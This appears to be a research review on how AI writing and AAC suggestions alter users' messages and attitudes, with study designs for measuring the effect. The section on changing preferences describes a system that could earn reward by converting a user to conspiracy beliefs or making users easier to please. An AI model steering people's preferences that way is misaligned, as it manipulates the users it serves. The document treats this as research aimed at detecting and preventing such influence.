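| Route | What the user might do | What detects it |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting the words | Select the phrase | A log of insertions, matched against the final text |
| Imitating the idea | Ignore the phrase but type "tasty" | Topics and opinions in the self-typed words, compared with writers who saw different suggestions or none |
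| Dropping a thought | Talk about the flavour and never mention the salt | Comparison with unassisted messages for length, detail and unusual words |

Acceptance is the easiest to measure. Agarwal and colleagues measured the share of each final essay that came from suggestions, counting only text that survived editing. It was 53% for Indian writers and 42% for Americans, although participants accepted only 12% of the suggestions they saw. A developer who looked only at the acceptance rate would badly underestimate how much of the text came from the model. The share of text is still a crude measure of influence, as it was for the email drafts.

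In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) looked for imitation in 1,291 sessions from an earlier experiment in which people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Participants had a GPT-3-based assistant that favoured social media, one that criticised it, or no assistant. The researchers sorted the suggestions and essays into 20 topics, and separated the text people had typed from the text they had accepted.

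When people saw at least one suggestion on a topic, the odds that the topic appeared in their essay were 3.97 times as high. The odds that it appeared in the text they typed themselves were 1.65 times as high. If a topic would otherwise come up in 20% of essays, these ratios correspond to about 50% and 29%.

These ratios probably overstate the effect, because the assistant based its suggestions on what the person had already typed. Someone already writing about loneliness would get more suggestions about it. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis isn't strictly causal. Comparing the randomly assigned groups gives stronger causal evidence. People with the critical assistant devoted more of their essays to addiction, bullying and loneliness than people with no assistant, and people with the favourable one wrote more about global connections. Both assisted groups also covered a narrower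 range of topics. But the group figures include suggested text that people accepted, so they don't isolate imitation.

Interviews with 19 other writers help explain how suggestions change what people write. One said that misinformation and hate speech would not have come to mind without the suggestions. Two others disagreed with what the assistant suggested and wrote arguments against it. Those arguments were sincere, but their subject still came from the assistant. If some writers echo a suggested opinion and others argue against it, the average sentiment may barely change, but a count of topics would still show that the suggestions shaped both sets of essays.

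The log of an assisted session doesn't record thoughts the writer dropped, so only a comparison with unassisted text can reveal them. The missing words in the captioning study are the best evidence so far. Arnold suggests that a keyboard can lead people to skip a word by offering the one after it. Someone about to type "green" in "a green tennis court" sees "tennis", taps it, and leaves out the colour. When he replayed the 436 unassisted captions through the model, 299 contained at least one place where this could have happened. "Red" and "white" were among the words most often at risk of being skipped.

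That analysis counts opportunities to skip a word and doesn't show that anyone skipped one. Captions written with suggestions always visible did contain fewer colour words, but the difference was about one word in every seven captions, and Arnold looked for it only after seeing the data. *Predictive text systems change what we write*, a summary from Harvard's engineering school, describes the writing as "less colorful (literally)", which is a little strong for an exploratory result.

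Agarwal and colleagues give examples of larger omissions. One unassisted essay about the Hindu festival of Diwali described worshipping the goddess Lakshmi with the family and lighting earthen lamps. An assisted essay mentioned lights, sweets, gifts and happiness, which could describe festivals almost anywhere. Different people wrote the two essays, so we can't tell whether the second writer thought of worship and left it out. But a developer who learned preferences from the second essay would still get a vaguer picture of what its writer values about Diwali.

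### What carries over to AAC users

Participants in these experiments could reject a suggestion by continuing to type. In the study by Agarwal and colleagues, 69% of rejected suggestions were dismissed within half a second, perhaps often without being read. Rejecting a suggestion may take AAC users far more time, because typing a different five-word phrase takes about 10 seconds on a phone, but about half a minute by eye gaze and nearly three minutes by switch.

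For this reason, accepting words probably has a larger effect for many AAC users than for the people in these studies. It won't for all of them, since the AAC user who typed on a phone and logged his own conversations accepted words in only about 2% of his messages. Access method is likely to matter more than whether someone uses AAC.

Imitation should also carry over, because it depends on reading a suggestion and not on typing speed. But it may be harder to detect when most of a message comes from suggestions, because there is little self-typed text in which an imitated idea could appear.

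Suggestions made captions slightly shorter, but those writers could easily type a full sentence unaided. Suggestions might instead help AAC users include thoughts they would otherwise drop. For example, a user who would have entered only "salty" might use a suggestion to add thanks. Simply comparing the message with unassisted text would attribute the thanks to the device's influence, even though the user already had them in mind.

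No published experiment seems to measure how suggestions shift the content of AAC users' messages. AAC studies have measured speed, keystrokes and acceptance, and have asked users whether the results sound like them. Weinberg and colleagues mention worries that AI could make AAC users' voices more alike, but nobody can yet estimate how much this happens for eye-gaze or switch users. It would be a mistake to apply estimates from people who type freely to these users.

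The restaurant study is a useful starting point for such an experiment because its participants rated each restaurant before they saw any suggestions about it. An AAC user could rate a meal from 1 to 5 with one or two selections, then comment on it with suggestions either visible or hidden. The rating would give some evidence of what the user meant to say, which a comparison with unassisted text alone can't provide. Rating first might also make people less willing to accept suggested praise that contradicts their rating, so the experiment could underestimate the usual effect of suggestions.

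The comments would have to be short because, without suggestions, a switch user would take about 40 minutes to write each 70-word review used in the study of words and phrases. Participants would also be few and very different from one another, so each person should write under both conditions. Hiding some suggestions at random during everyday use of the device could supply more messages without long typing sessions.

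## Finding out whether the person's own view has moved

Experiments that hide suggestions show what a person would write without them, but not whether earlier suggestions have already changed what the person thinks. If months of suggested praise have made an AAC user like the catering more, their messages will be more favourable even with the suggestions hidden.

Suppose a user privately likes 60 out of 100 meals, and suggestions raise the share of favourable comments to 70%. If only the text has changed, developers can still measure the 60%, for instance by having the user rate each meal in private. If the user has come to like 66 of the same 100 meals, the private ratings will give 66%, and so will a perfect correction of the text. Only records from before the suggestions began will then show the original 60%. This change in the person's own view is called an attitude shift, and developers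 need to check for it before they treat unassisted text or private answers as free of the system's influence.

### Experiments with biased writing assistants

In an early test by Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, 1,506 participants wrote about social media with a favourable assistant, a critical one or none. In a survey afterwards, 45% of people who had used the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Survey opinions shifted by about 0.2 standard deviations in each direction and the opinions in the essays by about 0.5, so the text seems to have shifted more than the writers' own views.

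Jakesch and colleagues asked participants after the writing task what they had thought before it. They didn't ask beforehand because people who have just stated a view may feel bound to it. The assistants affected the recalled opinions too, by 14% of a standard deviation, so they are a poor substitute for opinions recorded beforehand.

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) went further in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, with two preregistered experiments on a total of 2,582 people. Dolan (2026) describes the procedure in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing in education. Some wrote without assistance. Others saw suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, set up to favour testing, and could insert them with the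 tab key. A third group read a fixed list of the model's arguments and then wrote without suggestions. Everyone finished with a survey that mixed the question about testing with unrelated ones, to make the purpose harder to guess.

People who had seen suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the assistant's position, on a scale from 1 to 5, than people who had written alone. The average would differ by the same amount if nearly half of them had moved one point. The suggestions also had a stronger effect than the list, so new information probably doesn't explain the whole shift. But people may pay less attention to a list they read once at the start than to phrases that appear as they write, so the comparison doesn't prove that the act of writing made the difference.

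The lead author, Sterling Williams-Ceci, gave Dolan three possible explanations. People may adjust their opinion to fit what they have written, they may infer their opinion from having written it, or the arguments for one side may be fresher in their minds. The experiments weren't designed to distinguish between these explanations, but the answer matters for anyone designing a device. Rejecting a suggestion should offer some protection if opinions follow from what people write, but not if reading the arguments is enough to shift them.

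Dolan reports that opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% of people with suggestions who accepted none of them. But Williams-Ceci's statement that "attitudes shifted even including participants who did not actually accept the suggestions" could mean only that the average shift held with those people included. If their opinions hadn't moved at all, a shift of roughly 0.7 points among the other 70% would have produced the same average. People also chose whether to accept suggestions, and those who refused them all may already have had firmer opinions. A better test of whether reading suggestions is enough to shift opinions would randomly assign some writers to see suggestions they cannot insert. Such an effect is still plausible, since the writers studied by Bhat and colleagues brought suggested topics into sentences they typed themselves.

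The second experiment had a proper baseline because the researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before the writing task. They then randomly assigned each person one of four topics: the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms, or fracking. The assistant, now running on GPT-4, leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant answering whether the death penalty should be illegal typed "In my view", and the assistant suggested the argument that the death penalty violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. Participants who wrote with the assistant moved from their earlier positions towards the assistant's, while the control group did not.

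About three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that the assistant had influenced them. The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards, but neither reduced the shift. People can fail to notice even when the option they chose is swapped for another, so it isn't surprising that they miss the influence of suggestions. A developer can't rely on asking users to find out whether suggestions have changed their minds, and a notice on the device would probably not prevent the change.

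These assistants were designed to favour one side, which ordinary predictive text rarely does so consistently. But participants used them for only one essay, and an AAC user may see suggestions for years. The subject also matters, because few people have first-hand experience of fracking, while an AAC user commenting on the soup has tasted it. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) review research on changing preferences and note that making a choice alters later preferences mostly when the original preference was weak or uncertain. A user's opinion of the catering in general is therefore probably easier to shift than their opinion that today's soup is too salty.

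### Errors that people learn from an AI

Two sets of experiments on judgement tasks show how people can carry an AI's bias into answers they give without it. In one experiment from Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants saw 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were sad and half were happy. The first 50 participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time, and an AI trained on their answers did so about 65% of the time. (Why training enlarges a small bias matters when developers retrain a predictor on its users' text.)

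A new group then did the task alone and answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. In the next 300 trials, they gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and could change their own. Their first answers, given before they saw the AI's answer for that set of faces, were "more sad" 56.3% of the time on average and 61.4% in the final block. People who saw other people's answers instead of the AI's did not become more biased. The participants who saw the AI's answers had thus learned a general bias towards "sad", though the researchers measured it between exposures to the AI and not after a break.

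Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested whether people keep making an AI's errors once they stop seeing its labels. Participants learned to diagnose an invented disease from images of tissue by judging whether dark or light cells were in the majority. A simulated AI labelled 50 of 60 images correctly but was wrong about all ten with one particular 40:60 mix. In the first experiment, with 169 students, those who saw its labels misclassified 2.2 of these ten images on average, compared with 0.7 for those who worked alone. In the second, 100 people classified 60 images with the AI and then 25 without it, and they continued to make the same kind of error on their own.

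Both tasks have correct answers, so researchers can count a change as an error. Whether someone likes soup has no correct answer, and a person who comes to like it hasn't made a mistake. The participants also had some reason to defer to the AI. Vicente and Matute's system was right five times out of six, and Glickman and Sharot point out that learning from a source one believes to be more accurate can be rational. But a communication device has no such expertise about its user's tastes.

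These differences suggest that opinions about food or friends will be harder to change than a rule learned ten minutes earlier. But communication aids could make opinions easier to change, because the device speaks an accepted suggestion as the user's own words and other people then respond to it, whereas the AI's labels remained someone else's advice. For example, a cook who hears that the soup was delicious will serve more of it. The judgement experiments make it plausible that an influence can outlast the suggestions, but developers can't use them to estimate how large it would be for preferences.

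### Measuring before, after and following a delay

Developers need to ask people for their views three times, and ask a comparison group on the same schedule, to tell whether people's views have changed or only their text has.

1. Some weeks before suggestions begin, ask each person about the topics of interest, mixed with unrelated questions. Use ratings that take one or two selections, and keep suggestions off the screen while the person answers.
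2. Randomly assign people to use the device with suggestions or without them.
3. Ask the same questions soon after this period of use.
4. Turn the suggestions off for everyone, wait several weeks and ask again.

The gap before the suggestions begin makes it less likely that people will feel bound by the rating they gave. The calculation then compares changes, not levels:

immediate shift = (after − before) with suggestions − (after − before) in the comparison group

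lasting shift = (delayed − before) with suggestions − (delayed − before) in the comparison group

Suppose both groups rate the catering 3.2 out of 5 at the start. The group with suggestions rises to 3.7 and then falls to 3.4 after the delay, while the comparison group rises to 3.3 and stays there. The immediate shift is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 points, and the lasting shift is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 points, a quarter of the immediate one.

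The comparison group is necessary because people's answers change for reasons other than the suggestions. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeatedly asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, over three to five sessions. Participants changed their answer to the same question 6 to 20% of the time on average, and did so more often when each patient had several points in their favour. Random changes like these largely cancel out in a group average but not for one person, so a single user who moves from 3 to 4 may not have changed their mind. Asking twice before the suggestions begin gives some idea of how much that user's answers normally vary. The comparison group also accounts for events that affect everybody, such as the arrival of a better cook.

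Each pattern of results in this table calls for a different response. All changes are relative to the comparison group.

| Assisted text | View soon after | View after the delay | Likely meaning | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | Unchanged | Unchanged | Suggestions altered the wording only | Correct the text; the earlier preference is still there |
| Changed | Changed | Back to the start | A temporary attitude shift | Avoid learning from text written soon after assisted sessions, even if it is unassisted |
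| Changed | Changed | Still changed | A lasting attitude shift | Keep the earlier answers, and decide which view to serve |
| Changed | Unchanged | Changed | A slow effect, an indirect one such as the cook's response, or chance | Measure again before acting |

An apparent lack of change is convincing only if the study could have detected a change. A study needs about 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.2 standard deviations, like the one Jakesch and colleagues found. Adjusting for each person's earlier answer reduces this to about 200 per group if earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.7. AAC studies often have a dozen participants or fewer.

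Hiding suggestions for randomly chosen messages measures how a suggestion affects the message being written, but it doesn't detect whether the person's own opinion has changed. The same person writes the messages with and without suggestions, so a changed opinion would affect both, and comparing them wouldn't reveal it.

With few participants, randomising topics may work better. For each user, the device could offer full-sentence suggestions about a random half of ten unrelated topics, such as food, football and the bus service, and none about the other half. Developers would then compare how the user's ratings changed on the two sets. The user would keep most of the help with typing, which matters because several weeks without any suggestions would be a serious loss to someone who types by switch. The method would miss an influence that spreads between topics, for instance if cheerful suggestions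 about food made someone more positive about everything.

A rating is also only a report, and someone who has just praised the soup may rate it highly to be consistent, without enjoying it any more than before. Their choice between soup and salad would be better evidence.

### How long a shift might last

Nobody has yet measured how long suggestions at the cursor keep affecting people's opinions. The experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested only short-term effects. Jakesch and colleagues thought the shift in their study was probably transient but didn't follow it up.

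Some evidence comes from other uses of AI. *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024) reports a study of 61 college students, some of whom did creative tasks with ChatGPT for five days while the others worked alone. The students who had used ChatGPT lost their advantage in creativity when it was unavailable on day 7 and day 30, but their ideas remained more alike. Developers therefore shouldn't assume that turning off predictive suggestions undoes all their effects. However, the study was small, and the students were producing ideas, not reporting preferences.

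*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) directly measured whether people prefer to share their feelings with an AI or a human. People who had just shared their emotions with an AI became more likely to choose one in future, even if they hadn't chosen it the first time. But the researchers asked for this choice immediately after the conversation, so the effect might only have reflected how recent the conversation was. They therefore ran another experiment with OpenAI, in which people talked to an AI every day for a month. Daily use is closer to life with a communication aid, but a preference that forms during that month could still fade after a month without AI. It could also have a harmless explanation, since a month of use lets people find out how good something is.

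For AAC users, repeated exposure could strengthen a shift in their views, or they could learn to ignore suggestions that don't sound like them. Only measurements over months would show which happens.

### Which preference to serve after a system has changed it

Suppose the delayed measurement shows that an AAC user now likes the catering more, and that the suggestions are the cause. Developers then have two sincere opinions from the same person and must decide which one the device should learn. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, set out this problem mathematically. In the usual model of a system that learns to satisfy someone, a fixed reward function, R, scores each step the system takes. Carroll and colleagues let the scores depend on the person's state of mind, θ, which the system's own actions can alter. The total score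 then depends on whose opinion counts at each step:

earlier view: R(step 1; θ0) + R(step 2; θ0) + R(step 3; θ0) + …

view at the time: R(step 1; θ0) + R(step 2; θ1) + R(step 3; θ2) + …

final view: R(step 1; θH) + R(step 2; θH) + R(step 3; θH) + …

θ0 is the person's state of mind at the start and θH is their state of mind at the end. In one of the paper's examples, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He would originally score each showing at −100, but the first one turns him into a believer, who scores each at +100. Three showings therefore total −300 by his original view (θ0), +100 by the view he holds before each showing, and +300 by his final view (θH). A system that maximises either of the last two totals will convert him.

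Serving the earlier view can trap people in it, even though it seems the safer choice. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that learns a user's preferences while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and then keeps encouraging those patterns. Similarly, an AAC user who has grown to enjoy spicy food would keep getting phrases for refusing it. Serving the final view respects what people have learned, but it also rewards a system for changing them. A device could raise its score by making the user easier to please, even if the food did not improve.

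A third option is the view the person would have reached without the system. A comparison group gives a rough estimate of this for the average user. Carroll and colleagues object that this option rules out improvements the system could have brought about. "Without the system" is also hard to define for AAC users. Someone with no suggestions has fewer conversations and hears fewer responses to their opinions, so the lack of suggestions may itself shape their views in an unnatural way.

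Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each can either encourage unwanted influence or make the system too cautious to be useful. The most cautious, ParetoUD, allows a system to act only if the person, in every state of mind they could reach, would rate the result at least as highly as doing nothing. Kanwal and Tran reply that doing nothing always passes this test, so a system following the rule would often do nothing. Carroll and colleagues concede this, and say that such cases may be a reason to ask whether anyone should build the system. With predictive suggestions, the rule may be less restrictive than it sounds. A device that offers only praise would fail the test, but one that offers both "The soup was delicious" and "The soup was too salty" saves typing for a user who holds either opinion, so the user would probably prefer it to no suggestions in both cases.

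Kanwal and Tran hold that influence is unavoidable and not always bad. They would let a system pursue a person's well-being within limits, one of which is reflective endorsement. This requires that, at the end, the person does not wish a readily available alternative had happened instead. The limit is appealing because a user who has thought about a change and welcomes it has a good claim to keep it. But the person judges from their final state of mind. Bob the believer would approve of his own conversion, so influence that is thorough enough passes the test. Kanwal and Tran also propose other limits, including protection against manipulation, and a system would have to rely mainly on those in a case like his.

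Averaging the earlier and later views doesn't avoid the choice either. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point out that someone still has to decide how much weight to give each period of a person's life. Keswani and colleagues think an AI should follow a change that comes from reflection and ignore one that comes from tiredness or inattention.

Developers can partly test what caused a change in opinion, at least on harmless subjects and with the users' consent. They could randomly give some users suggestions that lean towards praising the food and others suggestions that lean towards criticizing it. If each group's opinion moves the way its suggestions lean, the suggestions caused the change. If both groups come to like the food, the more likely reason is that they have been eating it, and developers can justifiably follow the new opinion.

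When the suggestions are responsible, the user should decide which view the device learns, after seeing both dated answers and an explanation of how the suggestions leaned. The explanation may not undo the influence, since debriefing failed to do so in the experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues. It would help to let the user eat a few more meals with food suggestions turned off before choosing. For everyday remarks, the device can follow the current view until the user decides, since they can correct it tomorrow. For a decision such as where to live, a person's earlier answer should stay on the record even if they now disagree with it, and whoever acts on the new answer should first ask them what changed their mind.

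## Collecting evidence that can separate the person from the system

Whichever view developers decide to serve, they have to estimate it from messages that suggestions may have changed. A log of finished messages isn't enough, because people with very different opinions can leave identical logs. Developers also need a record of what the user saw and a device that sometimes hides its suggestions at random.

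### Why finished text is not enough

Suppose a device always suggests a favourable comment about food. Let p be the share of comments that the user means to be favourable, and let a be the chance that the user accepts the suggestion when they meant to criticise. If the user never turns intended praise into criticism, then

share of favourable comments in the log = p + (1 − p)a

If 80% of the logged comments are favourable, the user may have meant all of that praise (p = 0.8, a = 0). But the log would look the same if they meant to praise the food only 60% of the time and accepted the suggestion half of the remaining time, since 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Someone who disliked every meal would also produce this log by accepting four suggestions out of five. Collecting more messages makes the 80% estimate more precise but doesn't rule out any of these explanations.

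Marking the accepted words doesn't solve the problem either. A marked log of 100 comments might contain 60 accepted compliments, 20 typed compliments and 20 typed complaints. The log would be the same whether all the accepted compliments were sincere, making p 0.8, or 20 of them replaced complaints, making p 0.6.

*Input Observer* describes a program that measures people's typing from their everyday computer use. The paper identifies the same obstacle: unlike in a copying test, the researcher doesn't know what the person is trying to type.

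Economists have a similar problem with default options. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, imagine a company that wants to use its customers' data. The share of customers who allow it is 40% when they have to opt in and 65% when they have to opt out, and neither figure alone shows what customers prefer.

The two figures together show more if the company assigns customers to the two policies at random and making an option the default never leads anyone to choose the other one. Then 40% of customers would give permission under either policy, 35% would refuse under either, and 25% would go along with the default. Goldin and Reck assume that people who choose consistently are choosing what they prefer. The preferences of the other 25% are unknown, so between 40 and 65% of all customers want to give permission.

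### Hiding some suggestions at random

A device can create the same kind of comparison by hiding a random 10% of the suggestions it would have shown. If the user's comments are 80% favourable whether or not the suggestion is visible, then showing it makes no difference and p is 0.8. If they are 80% favourable when it is visible but only 60% when it is hidden, then p is 0.6 and a is (0.8 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.5. The gap of 20 percentage points is the display effect, which is how much showing a suggestion changes the chance that someone writes it.

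The device still has to generate and store each hidden suggestion. Otherwise developers would be comparing moments when the device had generated a compliment with moments when it had generated nothing. It should also keep suggestions hidden until the user finishes the message, because the user would still see a phrase that disappeared after one word and returned after the next.

These calculations assume no carry-over, meaning that earlier suggestions don't affect what the user writes when the current one is hidden. Someone who has seen "delicious" every day for a year may type it out of habit. Developers can look for carry-over by checking whether hidden-suggestion messages differ when the previous message also had its suggestions hidden. With 10% hidden, only about 1% of consecutive pairs qualify, or five pairs in 500 messages. Hiding suggestions for whole mornings or afternoons would provide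 more pairs but would burden the user more.

They also assume that hiding a suggestion doesn't change what the user says. This is doubtful for anyone who types slowly. In the earlier example, only 45% of the unassisted comments were favourable, because the user skipped more compliments than complaints. The device should therefore record messages the user starts and abandons, although it will miss those the user never starts.

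Developers who don't trust this second assumption can use Goldin and Reck's approach, treating each occasion as one of their customers. In the example, 60% of comments are favourable even without the suggestion, and 20% are unfavourable even with it. On the other 20% of occasions, the user says whatever is easier. They might have wanted to complain but accepted praise, or wanted to give thanks but found it too slow to type. The share of comments they meant to be favourable is therefore between 60% and 80%. Even this range assumes that a suggestion never provokes the opposite opinion, but one did for some writers Bhat and colleagues interviewed.

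Health researchers already run experiments of this kind, called micro-randomized trials. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (Qian, Walton and colleagues, 2021) explains how an app can randomize the same person hundreds or even thousands of times. In its main example, HeartSteps, a phone app randomly selected whether to suggest exercise five times a day for 42 days. Each time, it suggested a walk with probability 0.3, a brief movement with probability 0.3, and otherwise nothing. The researchers then counted the person's steps over the next 30 minutes.

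The probabilities of showing and hiding a suggestion don't have to be equal, and Qian and colleagues recommend using the less burdensome option more often. Exercise prompts interrupt people, so a related trial sent no prompt 70% of the time. For an AAC user, the burden is going without a suggestion, which is a reason to hide suggestions only 10% of the time.

Lin and Qian (2026), in *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome*, extend the analysis to yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a comment is favourable, and to several types of message. Their method requires that every option has some chance of appearing and that the researchers know those chances. They also stress that the result depends on the policy in force during the trial. For a communication aid, the 60% would describe a user who normally has suggestions and occasionally loses one, rather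 than the same user writing after a year without them.

### How many messages the comparison needs

Suppose developers want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 80% and 60%, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. With nine visible suggestions for every hidden one, the number of messages with hidden suggestions is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.2 / 9) / (0.8 − 0.6)² ≈ 51

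The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Since these 51 messages are a tenth of the total, the user has to write about 510 comments altogether. Changing the share of hidden suggestions has a large effect on the total but not on the number hidden:

| Share hidden | Messages with suggestions hidden | All messages |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 79 | 158 |
| 20% | 55 | 275 |
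| 10% | 51 | 510 |
| 1% | 48 | 4,800 |

Hiding fewer than 10% would therefore spare the user almost nothing and make the experiment much longer.

A sample large enough to detect the difference may still give only a rough estimate of the preference. With 51 messages, the 60% has a margin of error of about 13 points, so the true figure could reasonably be from 47% to 73%. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 370 messages with hidden suggestions, or 3,700 in total. Smaller display effects also take more messages to detect. A difference between 70% and 60% needs about 207 with hidden suggestions, four times as many as before.

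The formula treats every comment as independent, but comments in the same conversation tend to be alike. If the device hides suggestions for whole conversations, developers should multiply the sample by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of comments per conversation and r is the correlation between them. With five comments per conversation and a correlation of 0.2, the multiplier is 1.8, so the experiment needs about 92 messages with hidden suggestions instead of 51. For trials with many participants, *Sample Size Calculations for Micro-randomized Trials in mHealth* (Liao, Klasnja and colleagues, 2015) provides a calculator designed for repeated randomisation.

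Only some messages express an opinion about the topic being studied, which makes the experiment slower still. The AAC user who logged his own conversations wrote about 71 messages a day during three months with suggestions. If one message in twenty were about food, he would need nearly five months to write 510 of them. *SpeakFaster Observer* collected about 5,500 utterances in roughly six months from an eye-gaze user and his conversation partners combined. Even if the user had produced all of these, he would need about eleven months to make 510 comments about food at the same one-in-twenty rate.

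Developers can reduce the burden by hiding suggestions only when the device is about to suggest text that expresses an opinion on the topic. If it hid suggestions in 10% of all messages, and one message in twenty was relevant, the user would lose help with about 1,020 messages to provide 51 useful ones. Someone who types with a switch might need up to four minutes to type each seven-word suggestion, so this could take 68 hours. Hiding only the relevant suggestions would take at most three and a half hours. The estimate would then cover only messages for which the device had an opinionated suggestion, which are also the ones that suggestion could have changed.

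### What the device should record

*CoAuthor* (Lee, Liang and Yang, 2022) shows how detailed a log can be. In the study, 63 crowd workers wrote stories and essays with GPT-3, which offered five suggestions whenever the writer pressed the tab key. Over 1,445 sessions, the editor recorded every insertion and deletion, each request for suggestions, each movement through the list, and each selection or dismissal. It saved each event with a timestamp and a copy of the text at that moment.

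With such a log, analysts can follow words through later edits. *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?* (2026) describes replaying the CoAuthor sessions while tracking whether each character came from the writer or the model. The replay shows exactly how much each inserted and how much of that survived. A log can also help trace where ideas came from. In one story, the writer accepted a suggested sentence that introduced a "Dr. John" and then typed more about him. Someone who had only the finished story would probably think the writer invented the doctor.

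The following records would cover most of what developers of a communication aid need:

| Record | Reason to keep it |
|---|---|
| Every suggestion, including hidden ones | Allows a fair comparison of visible and hidden suggestions |
| Position and order on the screen | Helps to distinguish liking a phrase from picking whatever is at the top |
| Display probability, the chance that this suggestion would appear in this situation | Needed to weight the data correctly if the chance varies |
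| Text already typed when the suggestion appeared | Shows whether the user had begun to express the opinion |
| Words accepted, including part of a suggestion | Avoids treating one word as approval of a whole sentence |
| Later deletions and edits | Shows whether the accepted words survived |
| Time of each event | Reveals pauses, quick dismissals and time pressure |
| Abandoned messages | Reveals some of what the user gave up on saying |
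| Other help, such as the phone's own word predictions | Prevents developers from treating assisted text as unassisted |

Deletions matter more in eye-gaze typing than one would expect from the finished text. In the SpeakFaster Observer data, the user's keypress saving rate averaged −0.18, meaning that he pressed more keys than the finished text had characters, presumably because he made corrections. The discarded letters might include the start of a complaint that he replaced with something easier, or they might be typing errors.

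People don't always see the suggestions their device displays. During pilot tests, the HeartSteps team found that about one prompt a day went unseen because people had left their phones in a bag or coat. An eye-gaze camera could record whether the user looked at a suggestion, but that is intrusive, and people can look at a phrase without reading it. Developers can instead compare messages for which the device displayed a suggestion with messages for which it didn't. This comparison is fair, though it measures the effect of displaying a suggestion rather than of reading one.

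Even a detailed log can't show what someone would have written unaided unless the system hid suggestions at random. *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?* identifies 194 CoAuthor sessions with fewer than three insertions from the model, but the writers in those sessions had chosen to decline its help. They may have been more confident or had an easier topic. CoAuthor writers accepted suggestions 72% of the time, compared with 12% in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, probably in part because the CoAuthor writers had asked for each suggestion and were told to collaborate with the system. Acceptance rates from different interfaces therefore can't be used to compare how much people liked the suggestions.

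Such a log is also a serious privacy risk because it contains drafts the user decided not to send and suggestions they never accepted. If a model has learned about someone's family or religion, its unused suggestions may contain private facts or false claims, stored next to the user's name. Recording conversation partners adds context but requires their consent. Developers could reduce the risk by classifying each comment on the device and uploading only the topic, whether the comment was favourable, and the display record. Nobody could then check the classification against the original words, so the user might agree to keep a small sample of full messages.

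### A first-person study of logging and personalised suggestions

The study by Weinberg and colleagues of the lead author's own conversations gives the fullest account of what this kind of collection is like for a user. For seven months, before he had a personalised model, he typed into a logging app that resembled the notes app he had used previously. The 19,764 messages averaged 8.5 words, and the longest was a 377-word update for a lab meeting. The app stored only his side of the conversation, which protected other people's privacy but often left out the question he was answering.

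Collecting messages before switching on the model was a good decision, because the model can't have influenced them. But the logging still influenced what he wrote. He avoided swear words, gossip and dark jokes, and remembers thinking, "I don't want the LLM to learn this from me."

Hiding suggestions at random doesn't correct for this self-censorship, because the device logs the message either way. Suppose a user wants to make 60 favourable comments and 40 unfavourable ones, but keeps 10 of the unfavourable ones out of the log. Then 60 of the 90 logged comments, or 67%, are favourable, even with every suggestion hidden. A button that pauses logging would let the user complain without switching to another app. If the device counted the unlogged messages without saving their content, developers would at least know how many were missing.

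He also had trouble deciding where one conversation ended and the next began. At a bar he might discuss chords with one friend, ask another about a sick father and then argue about philosophy with a third. Sorting these conversations as they happened distracted him from the people he was with, so he grouped messages by day. Developers who need to account for comments in the same conversation being alike would also need a rough substitute, such as starting a new group after a long pause.

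The team filtered the messages before training partly because training meant uploading them to OpenAI's servers. If an automatic filter for offensive language deletes angry complaints more often than compliments, the remaining data will be too favourable. Developers should count how many positive and negative opinions the filter removes.

The team deliberately fine-tuned several models to fit the lead author's habits closely, then compared how they completed openings such as "my research is". They chose GPT-4.1-mini because he thought it sounded most like him in both English and Spanish. It reached 81% accuracy on the training messages but only 40% on messages set aside for testing, so it had learned his past wording much better than it could predict new messages.

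He used the model from June to August 2025. After each word, a suggestion appeared in grey, and he could accept all of it or stop at any word. In the 153 messages where he accepted anything, he accepted an average of 7.5 words per message, a figure raised by a few long acceptances, including one of 55 words. He accepted about 1,150 words in total, or roughly 2% of everything he wrote if his messages stayed as long as before.

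In 114 of these messages he accepted every word offered, which the team interprets as strong alignment between the model and his intent. This figure leaves out the suggestions he ignored. While helping a friend fix code, he rejected 738 suggestions and accepted two. In more than two hours at an airport, he rejected all 130. The finding that he typed faster with accepted suggestions (42 words a minute against 31) has a similar weakness, since he chose when to accept them and the speeds varied widely.

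His diary nevertheless suggests that the model influenced him more than these counts imply. He noticed it steering conversations towards familiar topics and wording, "narrowing my expression rather than expanding it". He also accepted the phrase about analysing themes in responses, which he had not initially intended to say. Other people read his screen as he typed and sometimes mistook a grey phrase for his own words, so a visible suggestion can change a conversation by prompting the listener to react before the user has accepted it.

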